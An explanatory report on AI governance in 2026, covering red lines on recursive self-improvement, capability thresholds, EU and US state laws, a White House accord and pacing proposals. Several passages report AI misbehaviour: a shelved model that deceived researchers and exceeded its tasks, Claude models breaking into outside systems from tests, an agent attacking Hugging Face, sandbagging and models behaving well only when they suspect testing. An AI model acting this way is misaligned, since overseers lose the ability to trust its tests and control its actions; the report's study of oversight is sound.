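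Fewer governments signed the Paris Call of 9 November, but companies signed it too. The signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them first to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and then to complying with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. The French text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian text omits it from the corresponding sentence.

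The campaign could still claim partial success under its own plan if a UN resolution or a ministerial statement opened negotiations by the end of the year. That is more realistic than a finished agreement, but neither the September statement nor the Paris commitments to evaluation and accountability begin talks on a list of prohibitions.

### What twenty jurisdictions already prohibit

Negotiators often start from rules that several countries already share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines existing rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It defines middle powers as jurisdictions that influence AI governance but have no frontier developer of their own, which excludes the United States and China.

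Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills relevant to general-purpose AI. They found 101 documents and recorded what each section required, whom it applied to and its legal force. If a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. They used AI to help extract the provisions, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

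Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 restrict a use of AI, 24 restrict a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on use are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. The researchers conclude that existing national rules could contribute little to an international agreement.

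The gaps are largest in the areas with the greatest potential harm. When the researchers compared existing rules with the campaign's six areas, they found one prohibition on help with CBRN weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. The rules on loss of control have little in common. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates forbids AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, an assessment framework in New South Wales checks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, and Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers commit not to proceed in certain circumstances.

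Schwab and colleagues counted provisions by section, so a law with many short sections adds more to the total. They excluded defence and national security, where rules on weapons are most likely to appear, and general laws that don't single out AI-related harms. Making a biological weapon, for example, is a crime in many countries whether or not the maker uses AI, but such laws apply to the maker, not to the company whose model the maker used.

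Middle powers also have a practical reason to regulate use. Kenya can punish someone in Nairobi who uses a model to commit fraud, but it has little influence over how a company in California trains the model. The shortage of capability limits may therefore reflect where frontier developers are based more than what governments consider dangerous.

Enforcement is a weakness in both kinds of rule. About 56% of the prohibitions name no way of detecting a breach. Among those that do, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14% name anyone else to do it. Absolute bans do worse, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues explain that such bans usually appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints or ordinary policing. That may work for deepfakes, whose victims can complain, but a dangerous training run inside a company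 has no victim yet to report it.

### From a sentence to a test: recursive self-improvement

The campaign's organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, have since taken up a specific red line. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI). Four days later, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded to the leaders' statement in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), calling on companies to limit RSI immediately.

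Much of the drafting remains to be done. In August the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began an $875,000 project with the Future of Life Institute to develop ways of governing self-improving systems (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). A legislature that started with the sentence "no unchecked recursive self-improvement", for example, would still have much to decide.

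A red line against unchecked AI self-improvement first has to define the act it forbids. AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop the industry. The rule should clearly allow a programmer to ask a model for code, read it and add it to the training software. It should clearly forbid agents from choosing the experiments, training a more capable successor and handing the work over to it without anyone's approval. The IDAIS wording, "without explicit human approval and assistance", separates these cases and suggests that "unchecked" should mean that no person approved the step.

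The legislature must next choose what to measure. Inspectors can check whether a qualified employee signed an approval before a training run began, but not whether that person understood the decision. The legislature could require the employee to read a report on what had changed since the previous run, which changes AI systems had proposed and how people had tested those changes.

The legislature then has to set a minimum size for the runs it covers. The rule permits no unapproved runs above that size, but without a minimum it would cover every student project. Suppose it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the line California uses to define a frontier model, and to any later training of such a model that uses at least 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, takes about seven hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A developer could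 therefore start only three or four such runs a day on that cluster, few enough for people to review properly.

Someone outside the company has to check. A cluster's scheduling software records every job it runs, so an inspector could compare that record with the signed approvals to look for unapproved runs. The inspector would need a copy of the record that neither the company nor its agents could alter. Checking only at a model's release would be too late, because the forbidden act happens during development. Outside evaluators now work mostly under voluntary arrangements, and Schwab and colleagues cite complaints that access is inconsistent and that companies give evaluators days instead of weeks.

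Finally, the rule must state what happens after a breach. A company might treat a fine alone as a business expense, since it would keep a more capable model. The law could instead require the developer to stop the run, lock away the resulting weights and report to the regulator within 72 hours. Nobody could use the model, or build on it, until the regulator had examined it. A reporting duty is enforceable only if it specifies what triggers the report, who must receive it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction study, only three state both a deadline and a penalty.

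### Why precise lines drift from the danger

An inspector could apply this rule, but a company could obey it and still create the danger it was meant to prevent. Thousands of agents could run experiments on small models, each below the limit, and discover a much better training method. One employee would then sign for the large run that used it. Improvements to the harness could fall outside the rule altogether, because they need no training.

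Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. At 10²¹ FLOP, the same cluster could complete about 3,500 runs a day, and the reviewers would go back to approving them without real scrutiny. The rule would also cover harmless work, such as an automated test that retrains a model overnight to check for software errors.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even so, the interviewees were divided on whether red lines for it were a good idea, while almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

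The central problem, as a forecasting researcher at a non-profit put it, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Milestones suggested by other participants show why. One was an AI system that trains a model with seven billion weights entirely by itself, which would be easy to test but might produce only an unremarkable small model. Another was AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. That is much closer to the danger, but to measure it, an inspector would have to know how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

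Participants also worried about timing and enforcement. One thought a red line could hold back beneficial work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another thought AI might reach any near-term threshold without much happening, which would make the rule look silly. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare". Secrecy would make verification harder, and half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while only a fifth expected a public release.

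The study explains these objections better than it shows how common they are. Field and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 182 people and used an AI model to classify their positions for the published charts. They defined a red line as a limit that should "trigger a big response", which is closer to an alarm than a prohibition. Someone could reject an automatic response to a test score and still want to forbid companies from letting AI train its successors unsupervised. The interviews took place almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds.

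Transparency rules avoid the need to choose a number in advance. If companies had to report how much of their research AI was doing, regulators could follow the trend and act when it became worrying. But regulators would need the power to act, and a company that truthfully reported a dangerous training run would have met its obligations. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which draws on expert discussions at the Athens Roundtable, recommends developing red lines and incident monitoring together, so that evidence from incidents can help refine the lines.

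Drink-driving law in many countries combines a precise rule with a broad one. It is an offence to drive while unfit through drink, and a separate offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood. Police can test for the second by measuring blood alcohol, and a driver who is under the limit but unfit to drive is still guilty of the first. An AI law could likewise forbid developers to let AI systems build more capable successors without effective human control, and treat any unapproved training run above a set size as an automatic breach. The regulator could revise the size limit and the approval procedure as research methods changed, while the broader prohibition stayed in force.

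Developers would object that they cannot know in advance what a court will consider "effective" control. The regulator could give binding rulings before a project starts, as some tax authorities do for complicated transactions, but it would need staff who understand frontier research well enough to make them.

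## Tying a stop to measured capabilities

AI companies have mostly set themselves capability thresholds rather than outright prohibitions. A developer keeps building until a model reaches a stated level of ability, and must then have specified safeguards in place or stop work. People can accept such a rule even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who doubts that models will ever help make a biological weapon expects the rule never to restrict development, while someone who expects models to do so next year gets a commitment in advance.

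### How a conditional rule works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers later published similar ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version listed capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

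Writing a rule like this starts with a threat scenario. For biological weapons, the policy's 2024 version described attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialised expertise at the start. The next step is to test how much the model would help them. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic compared what such attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. The rule then needs a threshold. Suppose volunteers complete 10% of the planning steps without the model and 35% with it. Somebody has to decide whether a gain of 25 percentage points is enough help to count, because no experiment can determine that.

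The developer also has to name a response, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Finally, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and under these policies the company decides. Anthropic's policy created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer for this purpose, but the officer works for the company, which loses money if a model is released late.

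By August 2026 Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for helping people make or use chemical and biological weapons, according to a report on Webull, an investment platform. This approach lets a company respond before it has proof, which is sensible when a test involves only a few dozen volunteers and the harm could affect a whole city. But the response can still fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report, mentions a gap in the filters for chemical and biological requests that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months.

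### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In a 10 November 2026 amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met another of its thresholds, this one for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus may have been the natural place for the announcement, since investors can sue a company that misleads them in one.

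A company can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. The second is for capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, so that one year brings two years' progress. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Anthropic met the threshold the second way, and explained that it was relying on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

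The policy allows this, because it applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The 2024 version had similar wording ("observed or projected") but a simpler measure. It compared growth in effective training compute, which counts a better algorithm as extra computing power, with the average growth between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was two years' growth in a single year, or roughly a thousandfold. Outsiders could at least have disputed that number. The current comparison depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

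It was hard to judge whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) quotes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

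METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 5 November 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that the threshold had already been crossed.

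The best outside measurement available gave a range of 1.3 to 3, so it could not settle whether Anthropic was above the threshold of 2. If a rule required certainty, it would not apply until even the low end of the range passed 2, and by then the true figure might be well above the threshold. A rule that applies as soon as the developer cannot rule out a doubling would have applied months earlier. Anthropic's reliance on expectations also allows a rule to apply earlier, because benchmarks show acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In early November the company admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

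Outsiders, however, cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could address it by reading the evidence in private. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met, but a company that was less scrupulous or under more financial pressure could use the same discretion to delay the declaration.

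Anthropic did not pause. Its policy for this threshold instead sets out plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to watch for threats from "humans as well as AI systems themselves", do ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. These measures would help, especially the records, which would let people reconstruct what a swarm of agents had done. But Anthropic itself warned investors that it might lose sight of processes that become difficult for any group of people to understand or control. A reader of the 2023 policy would have expected Anthropic to stop work until it could rule that out.

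### From a promise to pause to a plan

Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Until then, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the stricter recommendations on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

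Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any laboratory worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, because the same rewrite introduced regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, without which nobody would know about the factor of 1.97. But the timing is awkward. A conditional promise is easy to keep while the condition is remote, and Anthropic withdrew its promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met one of the conditions.

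The argument about competitors is serious. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, they will keep advancing without the developer most likely to notice a problem. OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Once several companies have such clauses, one company's lapse can allow the others to relax their rules too. Companies would be much less likely to need these clauses if a law applied the same threshold to everyone.

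### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in October and would have handled more complex tasks with less human help in both ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

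This is better evidence for self-imposed limits than Anthropic's declaration, because OpenAI gave something up. It had just released several models in a month, and rivals were close behind. The day after the decision, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence for capability thresholds. The model failed because of how it behaved, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. OpenAI also withheld a release, which leaves the finished model on its servers. And outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed, because the company did not publish a pass mark for deception. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The public cannot tell from these events whether the engineers fixed the problem, which would mean the system worked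 as it should, or only taught the model to pass.

OpenAI also lost only one model for a few weeks, a small loss that a company can accept for the sake of its reputation. A true stop under the original form of these policies could last a year or more while researchers invent a missing safeguard, and no frontier developer has yet accepted such a stop.

### What the law requires in Europe, California and New York

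Legislators have turned parts of these policies into law. GovAI calls the policies a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws use training compute to decide which developers have duties.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, presumed to pose systemic risk | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties fall on developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
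| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
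| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The trillion-weight model in the earlier example, whose training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would fall under all three laws. Under these laws, the amount of training compute determines whether a developer must look for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show which abilities the model has. None of the laws specifies an ability at which development must stop.

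The European Union comes closest to tying a stop to measured capabilities, because the European Commission can act on what it finds. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities justify that, and a developer whose model is above that figure can argue that it is harmless. The Commission relies largely on a voluntary code of practice for the risk thresholds, which developers set themselves, committing not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable.

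California's SB 53 leaves the thresholds entirely to the developer. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them, and the state's attorney general can sue if the developer doesn't follow it. This gives a voluntary policy some legal force. But the developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent a rewrite like the one Anthropic made in February.

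The New York legislature originally went further, passing a bill in 2025 that forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though with a faster reporting deadline and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, California's maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of sales. The European maximum would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days of sales, which is enough to get a board's attention. Smaller fines can still matter if the violation embarrasses the company, but they would hardly persuade a developer to give up a model that put it months ahead of its rivals.

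Five sponsors of American state laws on frontier AI safety don't think those laws are enough. In September 2026 Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), from New York, California and Illinois, used *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* to ask the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

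### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Donald Trump signed a two-page accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

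- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company repairs the faults it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are put right.

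Banks use a similar arrangement, and it has merits. The first layer covers training as well as release, unlike many rules. The clause about hacking responds to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed over the summer, including four in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. A board committee that receives a written warning also can't easily claim later that it didn't know.

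However, the accord contains no threshold. A company could discover that its model could design a pathogen, report this through all four layers, and continue training the model in full compliance, so long as it regarded the problem as under repair. The accord creates no legal duties and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

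Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's view is compatible with the accord, whose signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. Legislation would then add penalties to controls the companies had already publicly accepted.

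On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order restricts nothing, but it will make limits harder to draft because the phrase now covers even spam filters in federal documents. Any American law against superintelligence will need to define the word very carefully.

An earlier order, of 2 June, is more relevant to thresholds. It asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration did not publish the framework for these reviews. In September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While it stays secret, a developer's rivals and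 the public can't know which abilities would lead officials to object to a release.

### Tests that miss abilities

Every rule of this kind depends on the test, and a test can miss a dangerous ability in several ways. It may be too easy. Models now score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research that the results cannot distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. Testers may also use a weak harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

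For the first two problems, testers can write harder tasks and use the best harness available, with as much computing time as a determined attacker could get. For sandbagging, METR tried two checks on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was holding back, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about whether anything in its training might make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the outcome as evidence that GPT-5 was probably not strategically underperforming, and the same monitoring caught many cases of cheating. This monitoring works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

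A safety margin helps with all of these errors. Suppose an ability rises by five points a month on some scale, the developer tests every three months, and new safeguards take another month to install. The threshold must then be at least 20 points below the dangerous level. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the margin has to grow to 40 points, or the developer has to test and respond twice as fast. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less safe as research speeds up.

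### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness of alignment tests is that a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested.

When a model says it suspects a test, a clean result proves less, even though the model isn't necessarily hiding anything. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it will misbehave in only 0.04% of them. In a thousand runs, testers should expect 0.4 incidents instead of ten, and they have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave there about 25 times as often as it did in testing.

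Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, which have the clutter and dull detail that invented scenarios lack. They can also suppress the patterns of internal activity that accompany a model's thoughts of being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour then rose somewhat in some tests, so the model's good conduct had depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested. This technique is promising but incomplete, since researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found. Monitoring after release provides another check, but misbehaviour at that stage can do real harm.

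Alignment tests are still useful. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, failed its tests. A bad result is strong evidence of a problem, so a law can safely treat it as a reason to stop. But a developer should not be allowed to continue on the strength of a good result alone, because that is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Developers who judge themselves

A company that designs its own capability tests, sets the passing threshold and grades the results can reach a wrong conclusion even if it is honest. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI would accelerate research substantially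 before automating it completely. Nine months later, it reported that this was happening.

Outside review caught these errors, but on the company's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a company with a veto can decide which reviews the public sees. METR takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, and its future access depends on their goodwill.

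The White House accord promises external auditors but does not specify who qualifies. Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, points out that one developer could hire a rigorous evaluator and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would comply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the auditors' own work. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from the demand, but the proposals are standard in financial auditing, where companies also pay their auditors.

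Auditors with good credentials still need access to evidence. Evaluators stationed inside the companies would see more than those who read a finished report, and a public authority could force a company to disclose what it prefers to withhold. The European Commission already has that power. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material it redacted from METR's assessment, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

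### Models that never leave the company

Rules that take effect at release don't cover the period before it, when a model may be most dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had developed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). A company can use thousands of copies of such a model to develop its successor without offering the model to customers. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was also still in testing.

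European law is unclear about whether developers' duties apply before a model reaches the market. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, but one of its recitals, the explanatory passages that guide judges, states that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. California is more explicit. Large developers there must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments, by default every three months, but the state can't order them to stop using the model.

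Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, with access to the models' reasoning. The companies had no editorial control over the report, though each could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. A law could require companies to give outside testers such access.

The threshold can also apply earlier. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests whenever effective training compute had grown fourfold, even mid-run. A legislature could revive that rule and add a test before a new model first runs as an agent on the company's own network. Developers would object to the interruptions, but testing a partly trained model takes only days, and the run can continue while evaluators examine a saved copy, so an expensive cluster need not sit idle.

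## Limiting how fast AI improves

Pacing means slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, testers have half as long to find a model's dangerous abilities before a stronger model replaces it. Supporters of pacing want to give testers more time. Unlike in a pause, developers would keep training stronger models, but they would have to wait or pass certain checks between steps.

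### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

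The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for coordination and doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had recently led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another.

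The signatories wanted government help because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does best if it races while the other slows, and worst if it slows while the other races, so both race. A rule that binds both companies solves the problem, provided each can see that the other is obeying it.

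A company can also use this argument as an excuse to avoid a step it is able to take. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks. Pachocki was thinking of a longer period when he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

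### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a more specific plan. In 2023 he had thought it was too early to slow down, but he now wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order.

The first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have begun work there.

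Outside evaluators have also worked at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks there and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which links to a report on the exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

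In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that parts of this are legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even if they mean well, so governments would have to authorise the agreement or impose the limits themselves. In the third step, democratic and authoritarian governments, above all the United States and China, would coordinate as far as they can verify each other's compliance.

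### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The urgency of pacing AI depends on how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

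Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7.

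The result depends on how the analyst treats the data. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, finds it unclear how far the result applies to more complex work, because many of the benchmark tasks have clear answers.

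METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR listed what Anthropic had redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot examine the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive.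 The redacted evidence on bottlenecks would help test its main assumption, that the acceleration will compound.

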